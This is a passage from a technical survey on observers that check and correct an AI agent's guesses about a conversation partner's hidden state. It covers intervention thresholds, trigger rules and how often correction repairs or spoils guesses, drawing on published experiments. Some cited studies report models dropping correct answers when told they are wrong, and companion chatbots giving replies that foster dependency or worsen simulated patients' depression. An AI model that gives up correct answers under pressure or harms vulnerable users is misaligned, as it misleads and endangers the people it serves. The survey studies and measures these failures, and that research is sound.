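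Some replies fit several states equally well. If the partner had answered the flight offer with "Let me think about it", the probability of that reply might have been 0.4 under both candidates. The agent's view would then have correctly stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, but the reply wouldn't have helped it choose between them. The greater risk is that a model assigns different probabilities to a reply that is equally likely under both. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *AutoToM* that their language model could misjudge the likelihoods when several hypotheses were similar. Their system, which automates the whole Bayesian calculation, still answered 80.9% of questions on five theory-of-mind tests correctly, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. However, those tests ask about written or filmed scenes, not a partner in a live conversation.

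The agent can also be misled by a partner who conceals something. Suppose the holiday customer says, "I need the cheapest option you have," and the agent assumes the probability of saying this is 0.6 for people who want to save money and 0.1 for people who want to relax. Its confidence in "wants to save money" rises from 0.7 to 0.93. But a customer who wants to relax might say the same thing to get a better price. If the probability for such customers is really 0.5, the confidence should rise only to 0.74. An agent that doesn't allow for bluffing will become more confident in the wrong answer with each bluff.

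*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tests how well a model infers an opponent's beliefs in repeated games between a seeker, who wins by matching the other player's choice, and a hider, who wins by choosing differently. An opponent that predicts the model's moves can adapt to them, so a reading that was accurate a few rounds ago may no longer hold. A model can also win by noticing which moves are frequent, without inferring any beliefs. The study therefore scores results, predictions and reported beliefs separately. Similarly, if a conversation partner answers most offers with "let me think about it", an observer can easily predict the reply but may still not know what the partner thinks.

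*Violation of Expectation via Metacognitive Prompting Reduces Theory of Mind Prediction Error* (Leer, Trost and Voruganti, 2023) tested an early version of the method on real users of Bloom, an AI tutor. GPT-4 predicted each user's next message and compared it with the real one. It stored what it learned from the difference and used this to revise later predictions. With this step, 33% of predictions were rated "wrong", compared with 43% without it. The share rated "very" accurate also fell, from 15% to 11%, so more predictions were rated somewhere in between.

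GPT-4 also gave these ratings, so the same misreading could produce both a prediction and its grade. For example, GPT-4 might mistake a confused student's politeness for understanding, predict that the student will say they have understood, and rate that prediction as accurate when the student says "ok". The conversations also differed in length, averaging about 6 user messages in the new version and 12 in the old one. Leer and colleagues think the new version's slower replies were probably partly responsible. Early messages may be easier or harder to predict than later ones, which could account for some of the difference in ratings.

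Checking an inference against what the partner does next can correct it too late. The holiday agent had to offer the wrong flight before it could learn of its mistake, whereas an informed observer can correct a guess before the agent uses it. Checking less often adds to the delay. The construction robot updated its beliefs only once every two steps, and the average task lasted 5.2 steps, so the second update came when the structure was nearly finished.

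The agent's own line can also change the partner's state. If the agent tells Anne that the post office is open on Saturday, its earlier note that she believes it is closed becomes outdated. An observer that compares her reply with the old note will find a mismatch, but the agent did not misread her and only has to update the note.

### Moving the check to an observer

None of the systems tested here has an independent observer. They differ in how much of the check they leave to the agent:

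| System | Who predicts | Who compares and revises |
|---|---|---|
| ToM-agent | The agent | A similarity model scores the replies, and the agent revises its guess |
| ProAgent | The agent | The agent |
| Bloom tutor | GPT-4, in the background | GPT-4 again |
| Construction robot | A separate module of the robot | The same module, which passes its estimate to the planner |

*A Metacognitive Architecture for ToM Revision in AI Agents* describes a clearer division, in which one layer performs the task and a second examines the first and revises its interpretation of the user. But a second layer, or a second call to the same model, can still repeat the first one's mistakes.

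An observer would help most with estimating the likelihoods. An agent that wants to sell the cheap flight may overestimate how likely someone who wants to save money is to give a lukewarm reply, and so keep its guess. In the holiday example, raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.3 leaves "wants to save money" ahead, at 0.54. An observer with no flight to sell has less reason to make this mistake or to project its own preferences.

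The observer should write its predictions before the reply arrives, so that it can't adjust them afterwards. A different model could then compare them with the reply. Neither step needs the hidden state, so the feedback can't leak it. The feedback could be, "You expected the partner to want a lower price, but they offered to pay more," which leaves the agent to find a better explanation.

A weaker agent could also use a stronger model's reasoning. When Yadav and colleagues gave Mistral 24B Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning on the counselling questions, Mistral's score rose from 6% to 60%. GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7%, so the choice of observer matters a great deal. They had masked direct references to the answer options, but the reasoning still showed how Gemini 3 Pro had ruled options out. Mistral may therefore have followed the conclusion without getting better at predicting people.

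Before relying on such an observer, designers could test it in simulated dialogues where they know the partner's hidden state. They would ask it how likely the partner's actual reply was given that state, and how likely the same reply was given the state of a different partner in a similar scenario. An observer that rates the reply about equally likely in both cases can't use the partner's replies to correct a misreading.

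## What makes the observer intervene

An observer can err by staying silent when the agent has misread its partner, or by interrupting when the agent was right. The *trigger* is the rule for when the observer intervenes. The table shows how six common triggers would work if the recruiter had noted that the candidate is worried about rent.

| Trigger | When the observer steps in | Main cost | What it misses |
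|---|---|---|---|
| Review every turn | After each guess or line | A model call every turn | Errors the observer can't recognise |
| Detected mismatch | The note conflicts with the hidden state | Requires access to the hidden state | Errors the comparison overlooks |
| Fixed interval | After every third turn, for example | Fewer calls, but later corrections | Errors between reviews |
| Low confidence | The recruiter is unsure of its guess | Little, if the agent already reports confidence | Confident mistakes |
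| Surprising reply | The candidate turns down a housing allowance | A prediction for each reply | Misreadings that happen to fit the replies |
| Sign of harm | The candidate seems distressed | A model that looks for distress | Misreadings that upset nobody |

A review schedule determines when the observer reads the conversation, but the pipeline also needs a rule for when the observer should intervene. ToMMA's observer, for example, checks every guess but is supposed to correct only those that don't match the hidden state.

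### How sure the observer should be

Let *p* be the probability that the inference is wrong. If it is wrong, feedback brings an average gain *g*. If it is right, feedback does an average harm *h*, for instance by making the agent drop a correct guess. The intervention also has a cost *c*, such as a model call and a delay, in both cases. Compared with silence, intervening is worth

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*h* − *c*

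on average. This is positive when

*p* > (*h* + *c*) / (*g* + *h*)

With *g* = 1, *h* = 2 and *c* = 0.1, the threshold is 2.1/3 = 0.7. An observer that is 60% sure of an error should stay silent, because speaking would lose 0.3 on average. The gain *g* already accounts for corrections that fail, so if the agent repaired only half of its wrong inferences after feedback, *g* would fall to 0.5 and the threshold would rise to 0.84.

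Two published rules are special cases of this one, though neither is for dialogue. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026) studies agents that carry out long tasks in simulated households and online shops. Its rule has no term for false alarms, so the threshold is *c*/*g*. With the numbers above, the threshold would be 0.1 instead of 0.7, and the observer would interrupt far more often.

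Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, leave out the cost instead. They use the rule to decide whether an agent should have a critic at all, so their *p* is the agent's overall failure rate. The critic should help if *p* exceeds *d*/(*r* + *d*), where *r* is the share of failing tasks it rescues and *d* is the share of successful tasks it ruins. In a pilot on household tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, and the critic helped slightly, as the rule predicted.

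The rule for single inferences works only if the observer's probabilities are *calibrated*. For example, about 70% of the inferences it considers 70% likely to be wrong must actually be wrong. If it estimates 80% when the true figure is 60%, it will intervene and lose 0.3 each time. Ranking the inferences correctly is not enough, because an observer that always reported half the true probability would rank them perfectly but never reach the threshold of 0.7.

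In simulated dialogues, designers can calibrate an observer by grouping its inferences by stated probability and counting how many in each group were wrong. They may have to repeat this for each kind of conversation. *Jev-ToM* (2026), which tests a decision model on nine theory-of-mind benchmarks, finds that the model's confidence errors vary across benchmarks. The paper warns against treating a confidence of 0.90 as a validated cutoff for accepting an answer.

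Choosing a better cutoff may not be enough either. Vasudev and colleagues tried six cutoffs between 0.4 and 0.9 for a critic that could undo a question-answering agent's last step. The agent scored lower with the critic at every cutoff, answering between 43% and 54% of the questions correctly, compared with 57% without it. The test had only about 100 questions, so the differences between cutoffs may be due to chance.

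### Reviewing every turn or at intervals

An observer can review often without interrupting often. The critic in *Opera* (2026), a system for coding agents, reviews the work regularly, but in nearly all settings fewer than a third of its reviews produced a draft comment. The system then filters the drafts, and only a third of them reached the agent when the coding model acted as its own critic.

Each review still requires a model call. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) reduces these calls with a simple filter that triggers a supervisor only for explicit errors, repetitive behaviour or very long tool outputs. A model playing a recruiter produces no error message when it politely misreads a candidate. The filter might detect the repetition if the recruiter brought up the housing allowance a third time, but the candidate would already have seen the problem.

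Reviewing less often can also worsen results without saving time. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a customer-service agent periodically checks whether it needs more information. It completed 28.2% of its tasks when it checked at every step, 27.3% at every second step, 23.0% at every fourth and 19.6% at every eighth. Checking at every second step took slightly longer overall than checking at every step, because the agent needed more steps to finish.

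The timing of an interruption also matters. In the question-answering experiments of Vasudev and colleagues, nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, on questions the agent would otherwise have got right immediately. A single early interruption often made it abandon a correct answer and start searching. When the critic could intervene only after step 5, the score was 53%, about as good as with the best cutoff.

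The agent's guesses about its partner are probably wrong more often early in a dialogue, which is a reason for the observer to intervene early. But the observer also has little evidence then, and the partner's next line may correct the agent anyway. An informed observer doesn't lack evidence, so it has less reason to wait.

### Low confidence

Park and colleagues call their critic when the agent has no clear favourite among its possible actions. They combine entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many actions, with the gap between the two most likely actions. A recruiter that put rent at 45% and friends at 40% would trigger the gap signal, even if it had almost ruled out everything else.

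The full system raised the success rate on household tasks from 24.6% to 78.3% while using about as many tokens as an agent without a critic. The system also fine-tunes the agent on its own successful attempts, which may account for much of the gain. The method is easier to apply to a game, which supplies a list of permitted actions, than to open conversation, where a role-playing agent would first have to list candidate states, as ToM-agent does.

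This trigger fails when an agent is confidently wrong. *CogBattery* (2026) compared 54 language models with people on a set of questions. The models were right 65.9% of the time but reported an average confidence of 85.9%, while people were right 72.2% of the time and reported 79.3%. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models were more confident in the right one only 57% of the time, compared with 71% for people and 50% for guessing.

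*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeds their success rate, but describes the scores as useful for ranking. An observer could start with the least confident guesses, though it would still need calibration to determine where to stop.

Even the ranking was almost useless in the negotiations that Li, Chen and colleagues studied. The reader's confidence always stayed fairly close to 0.5, so an observer would never have intervened with a threshold of 0.7 and would have intervened every time with a threshold of 0.1.

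### A surprising reply

A reply can be surprising without showing that the earlier inference was wrong. If the candidate unexpectedly mentions a sister who lives in the new city, the recruiter may still be right that the candidate is worried about leaving friends.

Liu, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Surprise*, tested what happens when a model revises its view after every surprise. The model followed conversations in which one person has a photo that the other can't see. After each line, it updated its estimate of which parts of the photo the two were discussing, and at the end it had to pick the right photo from a large set. When it made larger revisions for lines that differed more from its current estimate, it ranked the right photo first 0.9% of the time, compared with 11.7% when it gave every new line a weight of 10%.

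A third version also factored in the model's uncertainty and whether the new evidence would make its view more coherent. It reached 11.2%, no better than the fixed weight. The task concerns photos, not beliefs or desires, but the risk is similar in a dialogue, where an observer that reacts to each surprising line can discard what the partner said earlier.

BayesBeliefAgent, a system for cooperative cooking games, acts on a surprise only when several further conditions are met. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) paired it with unfamiliar partners who favour particular jobs, such as washing plates or chopping. The agent works on one job for several steps at a time, so it may continue after its partner has switched to the same job.

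The agent keeps a probability for each job its partner might be doing. It starts from how often the partner has completed each job so far. It then estimates how likely the partner's latest moves would be for each job, using its own way of doing that job as a model, and applies Bayes' rule. It interrupts its own work and replans only if five conditions hold:

- The partner's recent moves have a probability below 0.04 under the job the agent considers most likely.
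- That job has been the leading estimate for at least three updates.
- The agent gave it a probability of at least 0.65.
- The agent is in the middle of a job of its own. Otherwise it is about to choose a new one anyway.
- A cooldown of six steps since the last interruption has passed.

The agent checks for the contradiction before it updates its probabilities. If it updated first, its estimate might already have shifted to a job that explains the new moves, and the contradiction would disappear.

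Unlike Park and colleagues' trigger, this gate requires high confidence. When a confident estimate suddenly fails, the failure suggests that the partner has changed course; a surprise is weaker evidence of this if the agent had no firm expectation. The gate can therefore catch some of the confident mistakes that a low-confidence trigger misses, but it will miss a partner whom the agent never managed to read.

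Goel and colleagues compared the gate with three other triggers. The first caused a replan every ten steps, the second whenever the partner finished a job or picked up a relevant item, and the third whenever a separate language model recommended one. The table gives the average score for three of the nine settings, with the number of replans per game in brackets.

| Partners and kitchen | Gate | Every ten steps | Partner event | Language-model judge |
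|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plating and washing, open | 1533 (2.0) | 1490 (43.0) | 1510 (169.0) | 1480 (119.0) |
| Chopping and potting, open | 337 (1.8) | 515 (15.0) | 304 (50.4) | 403 (34.0) |
| Fetching ingredients, ring-shaped | 506 (9.3) | 416 (52.8) | 455 (110.9) | 558 (103.3) |

The gate did not consistently score higher, but it interrupted the agent far less often. When prompted to decide whether the agent should replan, the language-model judge chose replanning around a hundred times per game in most settings. Observers in dialogue pipelines may also intervene too often, since they are usually language models too.

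An ablation tested the gate separately from the probability estimates behind it. In the first setting in the table, the agent scored 1,533 with both the gate and the probabilities in its prompt, 1,405 with only the gate, 1,190 with only the probabilities, and 1,080 with neither. Adding the gate to an agent that already had the probabilities raised its score by 343 points (95% confidence interval 75 to 601). The interval for the score difference excluded zero in only two of seven such comparisons.

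The gate had a clearer effect on whether the agent acted on its estimate of its partner's job. In the open kitchen, BayesBeliefAgent identified its partner's job 79% of the time and ProAgent 78%. But ProAgent chose a job that didn't complement its partner's in 41% of the cases where its estimate was right, compared with 20% for BayesBeliefAgent. An observer that checks only a recruiter's note would miss a similar failure, in which the recruiter correctly notes that the candidate is worried about friends but keeps talking about housing because that was its plan.

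Goel and colleagues also varied the gate's parameters, but only in the first setting in the table. Lowering the required confidence from 0.65 to 0.55 raised the number of replans from 2.0 to 4.8, and halving the cooldown raised it to 3.7. The score fell slightly in both cases, but scores varied by about 400 points between runs, so these results don't show which values are best. They did not test the gate without the stability, confidence or cooldown condition, so it isn't clear that it needs all three.

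### A sign of harm

Some observers look for harm to the partner instead of errors in the agent's inference. SHIELD, a supervisor for AI companions, looks for harmful replies, such as those that encourage dependency or discourage a user from seeing friends. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen et al., 2025) tested it on 498 single exchanges between synthetic users and five language models. A psychotherapist on the research team judged 64 of the replies inappropriate. SHIELD caught 38 of these and wrongly flagged 22 others.

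SHIELD's warnings were therefore right 63% of the time. With the values used earlier (*g* = 1, *h* = 2), that would be too low to justify them. But failing to stop a harmful reply is usually worse than showing an unnecessary warning. With *g* = 5 and *h* = 1, the threshold falls to 0.18, so the warnings are easily justified. A detector that intervenes too often when correcting guesses about rent can still intervene too rarely to protect a vulnerable user.

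When SHIELD's prompt defined each risk in detail instead of only naming it, fewer exchanges still contained inappropriate content after its intervention (5.2% compared with 9.0%), but it intervened wrongly in more of them (4.6% compared with 2.4%).

Some warning signs can look positive. *SLIP & ETHICS* (2026) describes an emotional companion that has to distinguish a creative burst of energy from an abnormally elevated mood. The companion initially detected none of eight simulated cases of elevated mood. A more capable model detected up to six and raised no false alarms in ten cases of healthy high energy.

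EmoGuard comes closest to an observer in role-play. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *EmoAgent*, designed it to sit between a user and a chatbot that plays a character, and to send the character model advice. It has four parts:

- An **emotion watcher** looks for distress, frustration or struggle in the user's messages.
- A **thought refiner** looks for distorted thinking and contradictions in what the user says.
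- A **dialogue guide** suggests how the character could respond more constructively.
- A **manager** combines their findings into short advice that fits the character's personality.

EmoGuard runs after every three turns, regardless of what happened in them. In the ten-round test conversations, that presumably means after rounds 3, 6 and 9. A cruel reply in round 4 would not be reviewed until after round 6, and the last review could affect only the reply in round 10.

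The test users are language models playing patients with depression, delusions or psychosis. They fill in a psychological questionnaire before and after each conversation. For depression, this is the PHQ-9, which is scored from 0 to 27. An increase of five points or more counts as clinically significant.

EmoGuard also uses the questionnaires for its updates. After the simulated patients have discussed all their topics, it selects the conversations in which a patient's score rose by at least a set amount (three points in the main experiment). A language model playing a psychologist looks for the causes, such as a destabilising phrase. EmoGuard adds these to the instructions of the watcher, the refiner and the guide, and keeps the findings from earlier rounds.

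Qiu and colleagues tested EmoGuard with two popular Character.AI characters, a domineering chief executive named Alex Volkov and a man possessed by a demon. The share of conversations with a clinically significant increase in depression fell to zero, from 9.4% with Alex and 4.2% with the possessed man. Increases of more than three points still occurred in 8.3% of Alex's conversations, but these also disappeared after one update.

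These results are encouraging but tentative. When choosing the two characters for the test, Qiu and colleagues reported their rates without EmoGuard as 29.2% and 8.3%, and they don't explain why the rates were so much lower in the test itself. Each earlier rate came from 24 conversations about depression, so if the test was the same size, the demon's 4.2% was a single conversation. A further test with a character called Sukuna, run on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, showed a moderate reduction at first, and after updates the share of patients whose scores got worse fell by more than half. But the feedback for the updates came from patients generated by the same simulator as those in the test, and no experiment tested an interval other than three turns.

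EmoGuard watches the user's condition directly. The character model never writes down what it infers about the user, so EmoGuard can't tell whether Alex failed to notice that a user was hurt, or noticed and was harsh because the character is harsh. Advice to soften the reply may be right in both cases. But we can't conclude from a drop in depression scores that the character model understood the user any better, and EmoGuard would probably not correct a misreading that leaves the user calm.

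### Asking the partner instead

A trigger can also lead to a question for the user. Li, Zhang and colleagues built PROUR, a system that decides whether a customer-service agent should act, ask the user or look something up. In their example, a customer wants a "later" flight. An agent that only looks things up may book the wrong flight, because no database contains what the customer means by "later", while one that only asks questions may ask for a ticket number it could have found itself.

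PROUR first has a language model propose five interpretations of what the user wants. For each interpretation *k*, it estimates a probability distribution *p*ₖ over the agent's next actions, and it averages these into *p̄*. With *H* for entropy, it then splits the uncertainty in two:

- **Uncertainty about the user:** *H*(*p̄*) minus the average of *H*(*p*ₖ)
- **Uncertainty about the facts:** the average of *H*(*p*ₖ)

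Suppose the recruiter thinks the candidate is equally likely to be worried about friends or about rent. It should offer paid trips home if the worry is friends, and a housing allowance if the worry is rent. The next step is certain under each interpretation, so the uncertainty about the facts is 0. Averaged over the two interpretations, each action has a probability of one half, so the uncertainty about the user is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the recruiter should ask the candidate.

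Now suppose the candidate has said that the problem is rent, but the recruiter doesn't know which of two allowances the employer pays. Every interpretation gives the same even split between the two allowances. The uncertainty about the user is 0 and the uncertainty about the facts is 0.69, so the recruiter should check the company's policy. If both values are low, it should continue.

PROUR asks the user a question when the first value exceeds 0.25, and otherwise looks for facts if the second exceeds 0.20. Questions come first because the agent may not know which facts it needs until it knows what the user wants. On customer-service tasks for shops and airlines, PROUR succeeded 28.2% of the time, compared with 17.4% for the agent alone, 25.2% when it could only ask and 22.9% when it could only look things up. When a language model chose between the three options without calculating the uncertainties,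 the success rate was 25.8%.

The cutoffs do not carry over well from one model to another. With a different model, GLM-4-32B, PROUR succeeded 33.3% of the time with the original cutoffs and 37.0% with cutoffs tuned for that model. Each check also requires about 30 model calls.

In these tasks, 89% of the uncertain steps concerned facts that the agent could look up or work out, and only 11% concerned the user's wishes. In role-play the proportions are probably reversed, because the most important missing information is the partner's hidden state, which an observer that sees only the transcript can't look up.

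Asking a question is better than relying on the observer's guess when the transcript fits several states of mind that call for different replies. If a candidate could have any of four equally likely worries, the observer's best guess is right one time in four, while a cooperative candidate can say which it is in one line. If the conversation has already made one worry 90% likely, asking adds little information and may make the recruiter seem inattentive. If all four worries call for the same next line, such as offering more time to decide, the recruiter doesn't yet need to know which is right.

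The answer also has to be honest. A negotiator asked for their top priority may name a different one to get a better deal, and a patient in distress may say that everything is fine. In those cases, the observer could suggest offering the partner a choice, such as between a higher salary and an extra day at home, and judge the inference by what the partner picks.

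## Whether correction repairs more inferences than it spoils

An observer's feedback corrects some wrong inferences and spoils some right ones. Suppose a recruiter agent has made 100 guesses about its candidates, 50 of them right. If feedback leads it to correct 40% of the wrong guesses and abandon 10% of the right ones, it gains 20 right guesses and loses 5, ending with 65. If 90 guesses had been right at the start, the same rates would have corrected 4 and spoiled 9, leaving 85.

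Let *a* be the share of guesses that are right before the feedback. The correction rate *r* is the share of wrong guesses that the feedback repairs, and the false-correction rate *m* is the share of right guesses that it spoils. Accuracy afterwards is

*a′* = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

The gain is (1 − *a*)*r* − *am*, which is positive only if

*a* < *r* / (*r* + *m*)

For the recruiter, the break-even point is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. Vasudev and colleagues apply the same rule to whole tasks but state it as a minimum failure rate.

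The observer helps overall only if *r*/*m* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*). If the agent is right half the time, *r* only has to be greater than *m*, but if it is right 90% of the time, *r* has to be more than nine times *m*. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes this as a base-rate effect and notes that it matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

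In dialogue, observers should help more when partners are hard to read. The negotiating agents that identified their partner's top priority about half the time have a lot to gain, even from a mediocre observer. ToMMA's persuader has a very open partner and may already be right so often that only a very careful observer would help.

### Repeated rounds

The break-even point is also where accuracy settles if the feedback is repeated. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this for models that answer the same question again and again. If *r* and *m* stay constant, accuracy after *t* rounds is

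*a*ₜ = *L* − (1 − *r* − *m*)ᵗ (*L* − *a*₀), with *L* = *r* / (*r* + *m*)

With the recruiter's rates, each round halves the gap between the agent's accuracy and 80%, so accuracy approaches 80% wherever it starts. An agent that starts at 50% goes to 65%, 72.5% and about 76%, and one that starts at 90% falls to 85% and then 82.5%. Accuracy approaches 100% only if *m* is zero.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with eight models and eight datasets. They estimated both rates from one round of self-correction, and these estimates predicted accuracy well over five rounds. Accuracy converged to the same value even when they varied the starting accuracy. They did not test feedback from a separate critic.

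The assumption of constant rates is less plausible for guesses about a partner. If a transcript contains the right answer for only 25 of 50 wrong guesses, an observer that repairs 80% of those 25 and none of the others has an *r* of 40% in the first round. Of the 30 wrong guesses it didn't repair, only 5 have answers in the transcript, so it would repair about 4 of the 30, or 13%, in the next round. But it could keep spoiling right guesses at the same rate. The second round would then add much less than the formula predicts, unless the partner had said something new.

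### What the two rates are made of

An observer can fail to repair a wrong guess for several reasons, so it helps to split *r* into three parts:

*r* = *d* × *q* × *u*

- *d* is the share of wrong guesses that the observer detects.
- *q* is the share of those for which it gives the right advice.
- *u* is the share of that right advice that the agent applies correctly. This is the uptake.

Spoiling a right guess takes two steps:

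*m* = *f* × *v*

- *f* is the share of right guesses that the observer wrongly objects to.
- *v* is the share of those false alarms after which the agent gives up its right guess.

If an observer detects 70% of the agent's wrong guesses, gives the right advice for 80% of those, and the agent applies 90% of that advice, the share of wrong guesses repaired (*r*) is about 50%. If the observer also objects to 15% of right guesses and the agent changes its answer 60% of the time, the share of right guesses spoiled (*m*) is 9%. At these rates, correction breaks even when about 85% of the agent's initial guesses are right, and above that accuracy it spoils more guesses than it repairs.

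If the agent follows good and bad advice equally often, *u* equals *v* and both cancel out of the break-even point, which becomes *dq*/(*dq* + *f*). Making such an agent more obedient increases the gain or loss the observer causes but can't turn a loss into a gain. That requires a more accurate observer, or an agent that can tell good advice from bad.

The formula for *r* leaves out lucky repairs, which can be common. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested how well models correct their own reasoning. A Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1% of them, so most of its repairs didn't depend on detecting the error. It presumably worked through the problem again and reached a different answer. A role-playing agent could also reach the right state by chance when it guesses again.

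Poor advice can also be worse than none. When the models received their own hints about where the error was, the Claude model's correction rate fell from 29.1% to 12.8% and GPT-3.5's from 26.8% to 15.5%. The hints may have pointed to the wrong place or led the models to repeat the same faulty reasoning. An observer that detects a misreading but misidentifies which part of the guess is wrong could do similar harm.

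### Rates from question answering

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, measured how often correction repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones, though for question answering and with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their benchmark, CorrectBench, compares methods of self-correction. For this test they separated right from wrong answers in three sets of questions: GPQA (difficult questions that require complex reasoning), AQUA (mathematics) and HotpotQA (general knowledge). Claude then revised the answers using either CoVe, in which the model generates questions to check its draft, or RARR, in which it also looks up outside evidence.

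Over all three sets, CoVe had an *r* of 40.8% and an *m* of 7.5%, so it helps models with accuracy below about 84% and harms more accurate ones. RARR had an *r* of 47.1% and an *m* of 4.5%, so its break-even point is about 91%. The table shows the formula's result for each set, starting from Claude's unaided accuracy on the same benchmark.

| Method and questions | *r* | *m* | Break-even point | Starting accuracy | Expected change |
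|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe, GPQA | 31.6% | 8.1% | 80% | 32.3% | +18.8 points |
| CoVe, AQUA | 36.0% | 8.0% | 82% | 81.3% | +0.2 points |
| CoVe, HotpotQA | 52.1% | 6.7% | 89% | 88.3% | +0.2 points |
| RARR, GPQA | 30.7% | 5.5% | 85% | 32.3% | +19.0 points |
| RARR, AQUA | 49.3% | 4.3% | 92% | 81.3% | +5.7 points |
| RARR, HotpotQA | 51.3% | 4.5% | 92% | 88.3% | +2.0 points |

The expected changes in score are rough estimates, because the answers Claude revised seem to have come from several models. Even so, they show that a correction rate alone is a poor guide to how much the score would change. CoVe repaired more than half of the wrong answers on HotpotQA and less than a third on GPQA, but it would barely change Claude's score on HotpotQA and greatly improve it on GPQA.

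RARR's lower *m* may come from its use of outside evidence, which can confirm a right answer as well as refute a wrong one. An observer that sees only the transcript has no such evidence, so its false-correction rate could be closer to CoVe's, or higher.

Newer models still spoil some right answers when they review their own work. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when an error in a simulator should change a recommendation in computer systems research. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its own choices, it corrected 31 and introduced 10 errors, which raised its score by 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, for a gain of 1 point.

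Studies count these changes differently, so their figures are easy to misread. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports that self-correction turned up to 13.25% of answers from right to wrong on two difficult benchmarks, BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam. That is a share of all questions, including those the model initially got wrong. If half the model's initial answers were right, 13.25% would correspond to an *m* of 26.5%.

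*The Calibration Floor* (2026) finds that apparent gains from self-correction in models of up to about 12 billion parameters come mostly from format. The model gives its answer in a form that the scoring program can read, but its underlying choice hasn't improved. Scores for guesses about a partner could also be inflated this way if a strict judge counts a change of wording as a correction.

### Telling a model that it is wrong

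In CorrectBench, *m* combines an observer's false alarms with the agent's response to them. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) comes closer to isolating the response. Chang and Geng asked models yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, such as whether cars caused suburbs to grow, and then gave feedback on both right and wrong answers.

In their main test of this kind, GPT-4 Turbo received six kinds of feedback on 170 wrong answers and 49 right ones. GPT-4o wrote some of the critiques after seeing the question and GPT-4 Turbo's reasoning, but not the right answer. A causal critique might be that GPT-4 Turbo had overlooked a common cause. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote critiques of similar length without causal terms.

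| Feedback | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% |
| "Incorrect", without reasons | 81.8% | 30.6% |
| "Incorrect", with a critique based on the benchmark's explanation | 89.4% | 6.1% |
| "Incorrect", with GPT-4o's causal critique | 84.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o's causal critique only | 55.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o's non-causal critique only | 34.5% | 0% |

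GPT-4 Turbo abandoned right answers mainly when the feedback included a verdict that they were wrong. It never did so after critiques without this verdict, although with only 49 right answers the true rate could be as high as about 6%. Adding reasons to the verdict made the model less likely to abandon a right answer. This may be because a sound answer is easier to defend against a specific objection than against a bare verdict.

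GPT-5.2 abandoned 30.0% of its right answers when told only "incorrect", 27.1% when also given the causal critique, and none when given a critique alone. Its correction rates are harder to use because the share of questions it got wrong rose from 3.7% to about 99% between February and April 2026, with the same prompt and scoring. A change in the model behind the interface may explain the rise.

An earlier test with six models used only 20 right answers for each. "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon 20% of them and GPT-4 Turbo 5%, while the other four models kept all 20. In the later test, the same question made GPT-5.2 abandon none, so neither figure is reliable. For a causal critique in the earlier test, the paper also gives rates of 0.5% and 8%, which are impossible with 20 answers because each answer counts for 5%.

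Because every answer received feedback, these rates correspond to an observer that objects to every answer. A real observer would be more selective. The table shows the result for 100 guesses, assuming that the observer objects to 60% of wrong guesses and 10% of right ones, and that the agent responds as GPT-4 Turbo did.

| Right at the start | Feedback | Repaired | Spoiled | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
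| 60 | "Incorrect", without reasons | 19.6 | 1.8 | +17.8 |
| 60 | Causal critique only | 13.4 | 0 | +13.4 |
| 95 | "Incorrect", without reasons | 2.5 | 2.9 | −0.4 |
| 95 | Causal critique only | 1.7 | 0 | +1.7 |

Blunt verdicts work better than critiques without a verdict when the agent is often wrong, and worse when it is usually right. An observer could therefore start with blunt verdicts and switch to critiques as the agent's guesses improve.

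The correction rates would probably be lower in dialogue. On a yes-or-no question, "incorrect" reveals the answer, but a recruiter told "incorrect" about one of four possible worries still has three to choose from. If its original guess was right, however, switching to any of the others is a mistake.

The same weakness appears in other kinds of work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study by Mao and colleagues in which agents damaged correct work in six types of task, including coding, after being told it was faulty. It suggests that models may accept the premise of a request, so a model told to fix a defect will find something to change. The experiment that relabelled a model's own reasoning steps fits this explanation, since telling the model not to verify a claim made it far more likely to adopt a false one.

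### Counting repairs and losses over several attempts

Another way to limit the damage is to run the correction several times and take a vote. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems with four small open models. Each model wrote eight solutions to a problem. In each of four rounds, it continued or rewrote every solution, criticised it and revised it. The most common answer after the last round became the final answer.

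Bilal and colleagues counted recoveries, where the majority answer went from wrong to right, and regressions, where it went from right to wrong. Both are shares of all questions, so the change in accuracy is recoveries minus regressions. They also counted changes in individual solutions, and for some models and rounds, revision spoiled more of these than it repaired. The majority answers fared better, because a mistake in one solution rarely spread to the rest.

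The complete method raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, from 29.4% with an ordinary vote to 58.0%. The same process without the written critique reached 55.6%, so most of the gain did not depend on the critique. For the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding the critique raised the score from 80.4% to 81.6%. Another attempt at the problem seems to have mattered more than the critique. The method also used far more computation than the ordinary vote.

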